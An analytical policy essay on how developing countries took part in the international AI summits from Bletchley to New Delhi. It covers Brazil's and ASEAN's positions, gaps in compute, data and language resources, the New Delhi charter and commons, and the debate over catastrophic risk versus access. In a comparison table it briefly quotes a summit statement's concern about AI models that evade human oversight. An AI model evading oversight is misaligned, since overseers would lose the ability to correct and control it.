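Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, spoke at the New Delhi summit on 19 February 2026, mostly about who controls AI. "When few control the algorithms, it is not innovation, but domination," he said, according to the Brazilian president's office (Planalto, *Mission to India*, 2026). *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit* (Dias, 2026) quotes his argument that a handful of conglomerates were taking data from citizens, companies and public bodies without creating equivalent value or income in the countries it came from.

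Lula also asked for the United Nations to lead on AI. He mentioned a Chinese proposal for a new AI organisation focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, but said neither could replace "the universality of the United Nations", according to ANBA's *Brazil's Lula calls for UN-led AI governance*. He accepted that AI could help medicine, public services and food security. He named harms that Brazilians already experience, such as disinformation, hate speech and child sexual abuse material, rather than a future loss of control over advanced systems.

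The declaration included very little of what Lula wanted. It does not mention the United Nations or multilateralism, meaning decisions taken among states. The signatories instead supported a "multistakeholder approach", in which companies and other groups take part alongside governments. In CircleID's *AI: The Squandered Opportunity in India*, the Brazilian policy specialist James Görgen writes that Lula was reluctant to sign because of these omissions and that Brazil endorsed the text at the last minute. Görgen does not give a source, and Dias relies on him for the same claim. It is plausible because Lula had spoken against such omissions, but neither account includes confirmation from a Brazilian official.

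Brazil also had a chance to influence the declaration's text on safety, because it co-chaired India's working group on safe and trusted AI with Japan. Yet in the paragraph on that subject, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which is hard to reconcile with Lula's criticism of the companies. Either the co-chairs had little say over the declaration, or Brazil's officials were more accepting of voluntary measures than their president.

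Besides the AI summit, Lula's seven-day trip to India and South Korea covered critical minerals and a trade agreement between India and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, according to Correio Braziliense (2026). Brazil had moved closer to Asia after the United States raised tariffs on its goods. Dias reports that Brazil and India signed a digital partnership covering public infrastructure and AI, and seven agreements on health. In Planalto's *President Lula's press statement and press conference in New Delhi*, Lula said that he and Modi had agreed to aim for $20 billion in annual trade by 2030, up from $15.5 billion, and that he had promised $30 billion.

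At that press conference Lula said he had not discussed anything with Modi that might cause controversy, because "I came here to discuss convergence." He said he had not gone into detail about geopolitics or India's agreement with the United States. Dias presents India as having sidelined Brazil's agenda, since it had just joined Pax Silica, a US-led pact on AI supply chains, and wanted closer ties with American companies. But Lula's account suggests that he didn't press Modi very hard. After his speech Lula also met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and described his plans to attract data centres to Brazil, which, like India, wants investment from the companies whose power it criticises.

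When asked about middle powers, Lula said that developing countries should form blocs and negotiate together. He said that a small country negotiating alone with a larger one will almost always get a bad deal, like a worker facing an employer without a union. Latin American countries have not negotiated as a bloc at the AI summits.

### Latin America's common declaration and separate signatures

At Etcheverry's meeting in October 2023, 20 Latin American and Caribbean governments signed the Santiago Declaration, a common text that promotes ethical AI in the region. Only two of the 20, Brazil and Chile, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration a few days later. The table compares the Santiago signatories, as given in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2023), with those of the New Delhi declaration.

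| Declarations signed | Countries |
|---|---|
| Santiago and New Delhi | Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname |
| Santiago only | Argentina, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Uruguay, Venezuela |
| New Delhi only | Bolivia, Guyana, Trinidad and Tobago |

Ten of the 13 states from the region that signed in New Delhi had already signed the Santiago declaration on AI. Colombia, Peru and Paraguay were interested in the subject before India invited them, so their absence from the first three summits had more to do with whom the hosts invited than with a lack of interest. But half of the Santiago signatories did not sign in New Delhi, even though India had opened the summit to many more countries.

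Politics may explain some of these absences. Argentina signed in Santiago two months before Javier Milei became president, and his government has not signed any summit declaration. But its closeness to Washington cannot explain why it did not sign in New Delhi, because the United States signed there. For the small Caribbean states, a shortage of officials is a more likely explanation than disagreement.

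Ties with India may have helped in other cases. Guyana, Suriname and Trinidad and Tobago all have large communities of Indian descent, and they are three of the four Caribbean signatories if Guyana and Suriname are counted as Caribbean. The fourth is Cuba, whose head of delegation, Rafael Luis Torralbas Ezpeleta, called India's proposal for inclusive AI with a social purpose "very important", according to Lokmat Times' *India's proposal for inclusive, social-purpose AI very important* (2026). The wording also made signing easy. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) describes it as broad and generic.

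Distance still limited what Latin Americans could do in New Delhi. The exhibition had 12 national pavilions and one shared by African countries, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026), but none was Latin American. Sequera Buzarquis acknowledges in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) that TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights organisation, could attend because an Indian university and its research centre supported it.

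Latin American states have made more progress on building AI together than on negotiating about it. On 10 February 2026, six days before the New Delhi summit opened, Chile and 15 other countries launched Latam GPT, a language model developed in Latin America. Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence led the project, and President Gabriel Boric unveiled it, according to Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026). Governments that cooperated on a model could presumably also have agreed on a few requests for the summit, but they presented no joint position there, and no organisation signed for them. Etcheverry's common voice exists in the Santiago Declaration, but host governments have largely ignored it. The Paris statement names the African Union's AI strategy but not the Santiago Declaration.

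### Singapore's place at the leaders' session

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian state in the Seoul leaders' session, and this gave the region a role in planning the network of safety institutes. Africa, Latin America and South Asia had no such role. But Singapore is a rich city-state with much greater AI capacity than most of its neighbours, and its government signed only for itself.

Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country in the leaders' session at the Seoul summit, but the British list of participants also includes the Philippines. The Philippine technology secretary, Ivan John Uy, attended and spoke in favour of the summit's three themes of safety, innovation and inclusivity. Indonesia endorsed the ministers' statement. Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)* describes Singapore as the only Southeast Asian delegation in Seoul, which is accurate only for the leaders' session.

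In New Delhi, Singapore again worked mostly with partners outside its region. It co-chaired the science working group with India and Canada, and the three set up a network of institutions that use AI in scientific research. The network is virtual and connects researchers and companies through a shared digital platform, according to *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (2026), published by Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Minister Josephine Teo also co-chaired a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI with South Korea's deputy prime minister on 20 February (*Summary statement of the GPAI Co-Chairs GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi*, 2026). Singapore is the partnership's only Southeast Asian member, according to Glimpse from the Globe.

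Singapore knows how the leaders' group works and can help its neighbours by passing on drafts or raising regional concerns, if it chooses to. But nobody has appointed it to represent them, and its interests differ from theirs. Singapore gains from common technical standards because it already has computing power and testing expertise, while Cambodia has more immediate needs.

### Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand

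Indonesia and the Philippines, the two most populous countries in Southeast Asia, have been regular signatories at the summits and co-chaired India's working groups, but neither has ever joined the leaders' group.

Thailand has signed only the Paris statement. That statement may have especially appealed to the Thai government because it advertised a forum on AI ethics that Thailand was about to host with UNESCO. The New Delhi text had nothing comparable. This is a guess based on the timing, and a late approval or a lack of interest would explain just as well why Thailand's signature is missing from the New Delhi text.

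Cambodia and Myanmar, which both signed the New Delhi declaration, have large scam centres, as does Laos. The victims are spread across the region. Glimpse from the Globe criticises the Paris summit for barely discussing such threats to Southeast Asia, and reports that phishing attempts in Singapore rose by 174% between 2021 and 2022. Online fraud affects the region's rich and poor countries alike, so it could have been a natural subject for a Southeast Asian proposal, but the New Delhi declaration does not mention it.

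### Why Vietnam and Malaysia are missing

Five of the 11 states in Southeast Asia have never signed a summit declaration: Brunei, Laos, Malaysia, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. Malaysia and Vietnam are the most surprising because both have growing technology industries. Before the New Delhi summit, Glimpse from the Globe published three explanations for the region's low participation.

One explanation for these states' limited participation is that hosts invited only a few countries, mostly those with advanced AI research. This is convincing for Bletchley Park and Seoul but not for New Delhi, because India invited more than 100 countries, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026).

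It is also unlikely that some Southeast Asian governments declined to sign because they saw the summits as part of the rivalry between the United States and China and wanted to avoid taking sides. Vietnam and Malaysia do try to keep good relations with both powers, but China signed at Bletchley Park and in Paris, and both powers signed in New Delhi, so signing there could hardly have looked like choosing between them. Indonesia, which has long made non-alignment a principle of its foreign policy, has signed every time.

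Low spending on research is the weakest of the three explanations, because a government does not need a strong AI industry to endorse a voluntary text. In the AI readiness ranking that Glimpse from the Globe cites, Malaysia scored 67.4 out of 100 in 2022 and Cambodia scored 31.2, yet Cambodia has signed twice and Malaysia has never signed.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the summits are a low priority for Vietnam and Malaysia. Signing the declarations brings few direct benefits, and there is no penalty for staying away. A statement from either government could easily prove this wrong.

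### What ASEAN has done

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), to which all 11 Southeast Asian states belong, published a common Guide to AI Governance and Ethics in 2024 but has not used it at the summits. The guide contains recommendations for governments and companies. It is non-binding, so members can adopt different policies without sanction. Okolo and Raji mention ASEAN and the African Union as regional bodies that are developing their own approaches to governing AI.

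ASEAN has done less at the summits than the African Union, whose Commission signed the Paris statement. ASEAN has signed none of the summit statements, and the Paris statement does not list its AI governance guide among existing initiatives. The Philippines, which chairs ASEAN in 2026, signed in New Delhi only on its own behalf.

ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members range from Singapore to Laos, so a common negotiating position is hard to reach. Even a short list of shared requests, such as help against scams or better support for the region's languages, would need the approval of governments that have never attended an AI summit. Outsiders still see ASEAN as a possible partner. In November 2026, the text of an address by Lula to ASEAN repeated his argument that large technology companies cannot override national sovereignty, according to The Rio Times' *Lula Text Says Big Tech Power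 Is a Threat* (2026). An alliance between Brazil and ASEAN, which is so far only Lula's idea, would be larger than anything developing countries have formed at the AI summits.

### India's neighbours

Five of India's seven South Asian neighbours (Bangladesh, Bhutan, the Maldives, Nepal and Sri Lanka) endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although none of the five had signed an earlier summit text.

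India's role as host is the obvious reason its neighbours took part. Its diplomats had daily contact with these governments and could ask for their support directly. The Embassy of India in Kathmandu, for example, promoted the summit in Nepal, arguing that the concentration of AI limits solutions suited to local cultures and languages, especially in the Global South. India also had a strong interest in a good turnout, because its neighbours' absence from a summit for the Global South would have been embarrassing. *India's AI Diplomacy through the AI Impact Summit* (Nachiappan, 2026) describes a government that wanted to centre AI governance on access and the inclusion of the Global South while building supply-chain partnerships.

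Being close to the host may matter less than this suggests. Four of the five Central Asian states also signed in New Delhi, and three of them, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, were new signatories. None of the four borders India or belongs to its immediate sphere of influence. Some of the increase in South Asia would probably have happened under any host that invited so many countries.

India's neighbours were signatories but held few positions at the summit. None of them co-chaired a working group or had a pavilion at the exhibition. Before the summit, India consulted people abroad in cities such as Oslo, Tokyo, New York and Paris, according to Northeast Herald's *Big tech bigger diplomacy India invites China to AI Impact Summit*, which names no South Asian capital among them. Officials from Dhaka or Colombo could have joined the working groups as ordinary members, but India gave the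 more influential posts to larger or more distant partners. It may have taken its neighbours' support for granted.

South Asia also lacks a regional body that, like the African Union, could negotiate for the smaller states. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has not held a leaders' summit since 2014, largely because of the dispute between India and Pakistan. Nepal and Bhutan therefore depend on India or on their own small ministries.

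Pakistan did not sign in New Delhi. It had fought a short conflict with India nine months earlier, in May 2025, so an Indian summit was an unlikely place for it to sign for the first time. It is unclear from the list of signatories whether India did not invite Pakistan or Pakistan refused to come. Hostility to India cannot explain the whole record, because Pakistan also did not sign at Bletchley Park, in Seoul or in Paris. Britain did not invite it in 2023, and India co-chaired the Paris summit.

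Like Pakistan, China has a serious border dispute with India, but India invited China and it signed. A host can hardly claim worldwide support for a text on AI without China, while few people notice if Pakistan is missing. When a regional power hosts, it thus seems to bring in its smaller neighbours and can accommodate a rival that is too important to leave out. A rival with less influence over AI depends much more on the host's goodwill for an invitation.

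## Demands for compute, data and skills

Governments of developing countries have repeatedly raised compute, data and skills, though they have never brought a joint list of requests to an AI summit. Modi spoke about all three in Paris, and 52 African states promised in the Kigali declaration to build them up. In July 2026 India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the UN Global Dialogue that the Global South had to close its capacity gaps before it could take part meaningfully in governing AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026).

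The demands depend on one another. A university that has chips but no recordings of Quechua cannot build a speech system for Quechua speakers, and recordings are of little use without engineers. In a report quoted by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, the UN Secretary-General proposed that every country have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity across skills, compute, data and models".

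### The gap in compute

India generates nearly 20% of the world's data but has only about 3% of its data-centre capacity, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from the think tank Carnegie India. The United States has almost half of the world's data centres, according to Okolo and Raji.

These figures are a rough guide to AI computing power. They include data centres that store bank records and films as well as those that train models, and they count each centre by its location, regardless of who owns it. Google's planned $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam will raise India's share even though Google will control the machines.

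The Indian government's compute scheme had more than 38,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, at the time of the New Delhi summit, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Indian policy institute CPPR. Singh and colleagues report a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026. The government also planned to buy 20,000 GPUs to double national AI compute within six months, according to *The Big Picture* (2026), an account of the summit by the consultancy The Asia Group. That purchase would raise the number of chips by only about half, so compute would double only if the new chips were much faster than the old ones. One Indian company, Yotta, planned to install about 21,000 of Nvidia's recent chips at a single site.

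### What an hour of computing costs

The Asia Group values Yotta's project at $2 billion to $3 billion, or roughly $95,000 to $143,000 per chip, which presumably includes networking and cooling. If each chip ran continuously for five years, the investment would come to between $2.17 and $3.26 per chip per hour, before electricity and staff.

At that rate, a university team that used 100 chips for 30 days would owe $157,000 to $235,000. If the government paid half, the team would owe $78,000 to $117,000. The subsidy makes the project possible for the team, but the country still pays a foreign supplier the full price.

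The calculation also assumes that the chips are always busy. If they stand idle half the time, each useful hour costs twice as much. Chips are more likely to stand idle in a country with few engineers, so buying them before training people can waste much of the money.

India can afford to run such a scheme, but most developing countries would struggle to. At Yotta's cost per chip, a 1,000-chip cluster would cost $95 million to $143 million, more than Rwanda set aside for its whole AI policy over five years.

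### What access could mean

"Access" to AI, now often called "diffusion", can mean different things. The Ash Center's *India the Olympics of AI* asks whether diffusion refers to the number of people using AI tools, the number of local entrepreneurs building on them, or the share of the economy they reach. Cheap chatbots would be enough for a government that wants more users, but a government that wants local developers needs to get them computing time.

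The Statesman's *India AI Summit pushes ‘democratic diffusion’ of technology*, which cites Kavita Bhatia, chief operating officer of the government's IndiaAI Mission, among other experts, contrasts diffusion with the concentration of resources. But use can spread while ownership stays concentrated, since a billion people could use AI every day on machines owned by five companies. The practical options differ in how much they leave under foreign ownership.

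| Form of access | What a country gains | What usually stays abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidised hours on shared machines | Cheaper computing for researchers and start-ups, and a say over who gets it | The design and supply of chips |
| A regional data centre | Machines under the law of a nearby state, with costs shared among neighbours | The chips, and often the ownership and technical staff |
| Cloud credits | Immediate use of a company's machines, with nothing to build | The machines, the price once the credits run out, and the power to end the service |
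| Open-weight models | A finished model that local developers can download, adapt and run | The training of the next version, and the choice of languages and data for it |

A regional data centre like the one the Kigali signatories wanted would give a group of small states more control than credits would, but it would be costly to build and run. Singh and colleagues put the cost of developing a data centre in India at $7 per watt, among the lowest in the world, and water use at about 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year. At those rates, a modest 10-megawatt centre would cost $70 million, probably excluding AI chips, and use 255 million litres of water a year. Most of India's data centres are in cities that are already short of water, where they may compete with households and farms.

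Even countries that host large machines rely on foreign partners. The Emirati company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras are among the partners in a planned supercomputer in India that universities, start-ups and the government will be able to use. In their essay on hardware, Singh and colleagues advise India to gain bargaining power by building up bottleneck industries, such as the packaging and testing of processors, rather than trying to make everything itself. This is sensible for India, but Gambia or Bolivia would find it much harder to do.

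Open-weight models are the cheapest option, because another organisation has already paid to train them. Cohere Labs, part of a Canadian AI company, used the summit to launch open-weight models that cover more than 70 languages and can run on local devices. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) point out in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future* that users of such models pay only for the computing. They cite an estimate that choosing open models over closed ones could have saved consumers $24.8 billion a year. But developers cannot rebuild a model from its weights alone. They would also need the training code and data, which companies often don't release.

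### Scarce text, speech and tests

Developers train language models mostly on text from the internet, so languages with little text online are at a disadvantage. Seven languages dominate online content, and large models rely even more narrowly on English and Chinese, according to the Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI, 2026). For many of the world's approximately 7,000 languages, developers have to pay for new recordings and transcripts before training can start.

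Speech is important because many people would rather talk to an AI system than type, and some cannot read. Speech systems have to handle dialects and slang as well as standard words. The Indian company Gnani.ai launched a speech recognition model at the summit, and another, Sarvam AI, launched a language model with 105 billion parameters that covers 22 Indian languages. These launches show that local firms can build such models when they have a large home market and state support. Companies have much less reason to invest in a language with 200,000 mostly poor speakers.

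English also has far more benchmarks than any other language. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that developers use to score their models. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) cites Microsoft research showing that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. A company that does not test its model in a language may not know how badly the model performs in it.

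Translating English tests solves only part of the problem. Bhatia and colleagues give the example of tuberculosis, which is much more common in India than in most Western countries. A health benchmark translated from English into Hindi may omit the questions Indian patients ask about the disease's symptoms and treatment. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project took a better approach with Samiksha, a set of tests they developed with Indian community health workers, who explained which terms people use and how long they like answers to be.

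African researchers at the Global Center on AI Governance also warn, in the center's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input*, that leaving African languages and cultures out of frontier models could displace indigenous knowledge. Singh and colleagues argue that more datasets alone will not prevent such losses, because it matters who writes in a language, who digitises the texts and who helps collect the data. They want more investment in the communities that do this work.

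### Who controls the data and who gets paid

Data sovereignty can mean storing data inside a country, deciding who may train models on it, or receiving payment for its use. A government may get one of these without the others. Storing Kenyan health records in Nairobi makes it easier for a Kenyan court to enforce the law, but it brings Kenya no income if a foreign company builds a product from the records.

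Chandrasekhar and Ávila, like Lula, object to companies taking data without a fair return, but they focus on openly licensed data and software. Volunteers, libraries and archives produce these resources, while AI companies use them for free and receive most of the income. Chandrasekhar and Ávila propose licences that require anyone who reuses a community's dataset to give back money or a share of infrastructure. They also propose data trusts that can negotiate for the community. Wikipedia already keeps its articles free to reuse while charging AI companies for access through a dedicated data service.

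Charging for data could backfire for small languages. If few companies want recordings of a language, a fee may drive them away and leave its speakers with no products in their language. It could also shut out local start-ups that cannot afford it. Licences that charge only large firms would reduce this problem, though someone would have to enforce them across borders.

Trade agreements may matter more here than summit declarations. Chandrasekhar and Ávila write that recent deals between the United States and India, the United States and Indonesia, and the EU and Mercosur require governments to let data flow freely and protect trade secrets more strictly, but include no real commitments to share technology. If they are right, India, Indonesia and Brazil have called for more control over data in speeches while accepting binding limits on that control in trade deals.

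### Training users, developers and regulators

"AI skills" covers people who need very different training, so the number of trainees is a poor guide to what a country will be able to do. A nurse needs a short course to use an AI diagnostic tool and to recognise when it is wrong. An engineer who adapts the tool to local patients needs years of education and regular access to computers. An official who decides whether hospitals may buy it needs enough technical and legal knowledge to check the seller's claims.

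Companies have good reasons to train users, who may become customers, and developers, who may build on their products, but much less reason to train officials who might fine them or reject their products. Training for regulators is therefore the most likely to need public money. Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, has called for work on "institutional readiness" in the Global South, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia, Kenya urge global collaboration on AI capacity building network*.

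The New Delhi declaration, as published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists workforce development, the training of public officials and public AI literacy separately. "Training of public officials" could mean teaching clerks to use a chatbot, and the declaration does not mention regulators. Chandrasekhar and Ávila criticise its idea of literacy as too focused on efficiency and economic gain. They would also teach people to weigh the drawbacks of AI and consider alternatives.

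The summit's other work on skills was mostly guidance. According to CPPR, 24 countries endorsed voluntary principles on skilling and reskilling, and a working group produced a playbook with the International Labour Organization on helping workers through the transition. The Saudi Gazette had reported that a charter for the UN-backed network of training centres that Thigo was promoting would be adopted in New Delhi. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the organisers' list of summit documents, doesn't include the charter, but it also omits the playbook and may be incomplete.

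### The New Delhi charter, commons and company commitments

The demands for compute, data and skills led to two repositories, a charter and a set of company pledges. None has an announced budget.

| Outcome | What it provides | Who runs it | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI | Voluntary principles on access to AI resources | The declaration names nobody | 22 countries, or 25 countries and organisations |
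| Global AI Impact Commons | Case studies of AI projects that have worked | No permanent institution as of April 2026 | Signatories of the declaration "take note" of it |
| Trusted AI Commons | Tools for testing and auditing AI systems | A small secretariat hosted by India | 22 countries and UNICEF |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | Findings on how people use AI, and more testing across languages | The companies themselves | 13 companies |

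The charter is the most direct response to the demand for compute, but also the vaguest. In the declaration, governments describe it as a "voluntary and non-binding framework" to promote access to foundational AI resources and support local innovation. The Asia Group therefore overstates it in writing that it commits nations to expanding affordable access. Not all the declaration's signatories endorsed the charter, although the Ash Center implies that they did. CPPR counts 22 countries, while Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and international organisations. The figures agree if three of the 25 are organisations.

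The Global AI Impact Commons is a website of case studies from health care, education, farming and other fields. Each entry follows a standard format that covers results, partners and the money, staff and technology needed to repeat the project elsewhere. Singh and colleagues describe an entry on Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that African courts are now testing. They think it will transfer well because it needs few resources and the countries share a common-law tradition. If the legal tradition matters, the tool would probably suit Kenya better than Senegal or Mozambique.

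A ministry could use such entries to avoid paying for a pilot that another country has already run. But the site collects success stories, so officials may overestimate how often such projects succeed. Singh and colleagues want it to include failures, and warn that it could become an unreliable archive without a permanent institution and stable funding.

**The Trusted AI Commons** has the clearest structure. CPPR describes it as a set of linked collections of benchmarks, auditing tools, methods for reducing bias and guides to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. An informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors supply the tools voluntarily. CPPR suggests that a country like Nigeria or Tanzania could use shared benchmarks to check whether a system is fair before its government buys it. That would help a regulator with a small budget, provided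 it has staff who can run the tests.

Nigeria endorsed the Trusted AI Commons even though it did not sign the declaration, which makes opposition to the summit a less likely reason for not signing. Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom also endorsed the commons, but the United States did not.

The Frontier AI Impact Commitments are promises by companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Indian firms such as Sarvam AI. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced "two significant commitments" and then read out four, three of them about testing in different languages and settings. He gave no deadline or measure of success.

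The Asia Group reports a deadline for one pledge. The companies are to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems by the next summit, in June 2027. The Indian government hopes the findings will help officials understand AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. They would give ministries information they cannot collect themselves, but the companies keep the underlying data and choose what to release. A global average would be of little use to officials in Dhaka, who would need figures for Bangladesh.

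A company can keep the language pledge without improving its models. For example, it could find that a model performs badly in Swahili and only report the score. Bhatia and colleagues call the pledge a "massive step forward" but fear that it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent researchers to run tests, companies to publish detailed results, and developers to tell the communities they consulted what has changed. Anthropic announced related evaluations for Indian users with three local organisations, including Adalat AI.

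Companies are expected to report progress through the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme backed by the G7. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes it as a common structure for disclosing how organisations govern AI and manage its risks. That is a separate subject from how well a model handles languages such as Swahili. Tabassi, Tanner and Wirtschafter (2026) reviewed the first reporting cycle and found that the flexible format encouraged participation but made companies hard to compare. The OECD has since revised the questionnaire.

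### Thin promises and wide support

Chandrasekhar and Ávila call the declaration's support for shared digital resources symbolic at best. At worst, they argue, poor countries will spend money building open datasets that mainly help large AI companies. CPPR also sees a wide gap between what governments proclaimed and what they committed to, and notes that the Trusted AI Commons does not require anyone to audit systems in use. The evidence since February 2026 supports this criticism so far, as by December there seemed to be no public progress report on the charter, the two commons or the company pledges.

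Defenders reply that voluntary texts brought in governments that would have refused binding ones. The Asia Group argues that the voluntary approach lowered the barriers to joining, and CPPR, despite its criticisms, sees advantages in letting countries choose projects that suit them. The Takshashila Institution welcomes the focus on diffusion because the long-term economic gains from a general-purpose technology come from its widespread use. It also counts the support of rival powers as a success.

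Wide support is a stronger argument for the declaration than for the projects. Ninety countries signed the declaration, but about a quarter as many endorsed the charter or the Trusted AI Commons. Support fell when governments were asked to back something more specific, even though it was still voluntary. A small group could still build something useful and others could join later, but someone has to pay for the staff and computing.

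The most ambitious promise on languages since the summit was made outside the summit series. In September 2026, 60 organisations, including frontier AI companies, governments and charities, set a five-year goal of helping more than three billion people use AI in their own language and voice, according to *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (Gates Foundation, 2026). The text they signed, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* (Gates Foundation), covers more than the New Delhi pledge. The signatories want to collect data with consent, open non-proprietary data to all developers, set benchmarks that model-makers will use, and return value to the communities that take part. The agreement is also voluntary, but developing countries can judge it by whether their languages gain usable data and better models by 2031.

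## The dispute over whether catastrophic risk or access comes first

Governments called the first AI summit to discuss severe harm from frontier AI, but the fourth summit's declaration began with access to AI resources. Supporters of the frontier-risk agenda think the summits gave up work that no other meeting was doing, while supporters of the access agenda think the early summits mainly served the few countries that build frontier models.

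### How the wording changed

| Text | Gravest danger mentioned | Developing countries and access |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | One clause on capacity building |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | "Severe risks", including help with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight | A section on inclusivity, the last of three |
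| Paris statement, 2025 | Risks to "information integrity" | Accessibility and digital divides, first of six priorities |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None, only "potential security aspects" that need more study | Democratising AI resources, first of seven subjects |

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* lists bias, privacy, fairness and other problems with AI already in use, and calls them all critically important, before it turns to frontier models and the risk of catastrophe. The joint work the governments agreed on at Bletchley Park was narrower and consisted of identifying safety risks and building policies to deal with them.

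In Seoul, ministers described the dangers more precisely but spent more of their statement on other subjects. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) has six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation and three on inclusivity. Under inclusivity, ministers encouraged developing countries to join discussions on the UN's development goals. The safety paragraphs contain no such invitation. The ministers hoped to have proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit, but the Paris statement does not mention thresholds.

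The Paris statement, as published by the Élysée, covers safety in one three-sentence paragraph. There, governments praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came from them, and promised to keep working on information integrity and transparency. The word "risk" appears once in the statement, compared with 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration.

It does not occur in the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, and neither do "harm" and "safety". India's preparatory group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration's heading is "Secure and Trusted AI". The change narrows the subject. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) uses "safety" for preventing any unintended harm from AI, and "security" mainly for protecting AI systems against attackers and for cyber defence.

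The New Delhi text also leaves out the harms that AI already causes. Lula spoke at the summit about disinformation and hate speech, but the declaration does not mention them, or bias, privacy or human rights. The Bletchley Declaration, which critics associate with remote dangers, covers more of these problems. Between 2023 and 2026, governments wrote less about both present and future harms and more about opportunity.

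### The case for access first

Countries without AI are already losing out, or soon will be. The World Bank's private-sector lender, the IFC, warns in *Accelerating AI Investment in Emerging Markets* that the digital divide could keep growing, because AI moves faster and is more complex than earlier technologies. A panel at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) meetings in April 2026 discussed how uneven adoption could do the most damage to jobs, wages and tax revenue in emerging markets, according to Central Banking's *Global AI imbalances expected to hit emerging markets hardest*. A country whose call centres lose their foreign clients to AI loses the wages and taxes whether or not its own firms use the technology. Its ministers have good reason to address those losses before catastrophic risks from weapons that do not yet exist.

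The usual reply is that the size of a loss matters as well as its certainty. A 1% yearly chance of losing $200 billion averages $2 billion a year, which is more than a certain yearly loss of $1 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has a reliable probability for an AI catastrophe, so each side can choose numbers that suit it. The reply shows that governments should not ignore severe risk, but it cannot show that they should put it first.

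Another argument for access concerns who writes the rules. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* notes that most frameworks for governing AI come from Washington, Brussels and Beijing. The Indonesian consultant Tuhu Nugraha argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) that most Southern countries enter the field as users or markets, with little say over what counts as harm or where the thresholds are set. A threshold that suits one country may not suit another. A $500 million loss from an attack would be small for the United States but would equal about a fifth of Gambia's annual output.

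Restrictions on dangerous technology can also protect those who already have it. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Epoch AI figures cited in Nolan (2026), *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The United States limits exports of advanced chips to keep them from Chinese developers, but the limits also affect other countries. The American analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told an Indian newspaper that Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia face curbs because they had acted as transshipment routes (Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026)). Such curbs could make it harder for a Malaysian university to buy chips, even if it has never resold any.

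But the AI summits did not impose those limits. None of the declarations restricts chip sales or model releases, and at Bletchley Park governments placed the heaviest responsibility for safety on developers. The fear of a locked-in lead is a strong objection to American export policy but a weaker one to discussing severe risk at a summit, where developing countries can at least complain about such policies in person.

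### The case for severe risk first

A computer attack or an engineered disease that begins in a rich country can reach a poor one within days, and the poor country will probably be less able to cope. According to Computer Weekly, the IMF has warned that cyber risk "does not respect borders" and that emerging economies are disproportionately exposed. Many of these countries have no national strategy or regulations for cybersecurity in finance, according to FinDev Gateway (2026), a site on financial services for the poor. FinDev Gateway expects the newest models to put them further behind, and says those exposed include small banks, microfinance lenders and mobile money operators.

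Segun and colleagues give evidence from Africa. Kenya recorded about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, presumably including every automated probe. In Ghana, fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives in mobile money scams. AI tools that find software flaws could also help attackers break into poorly defended government websites.

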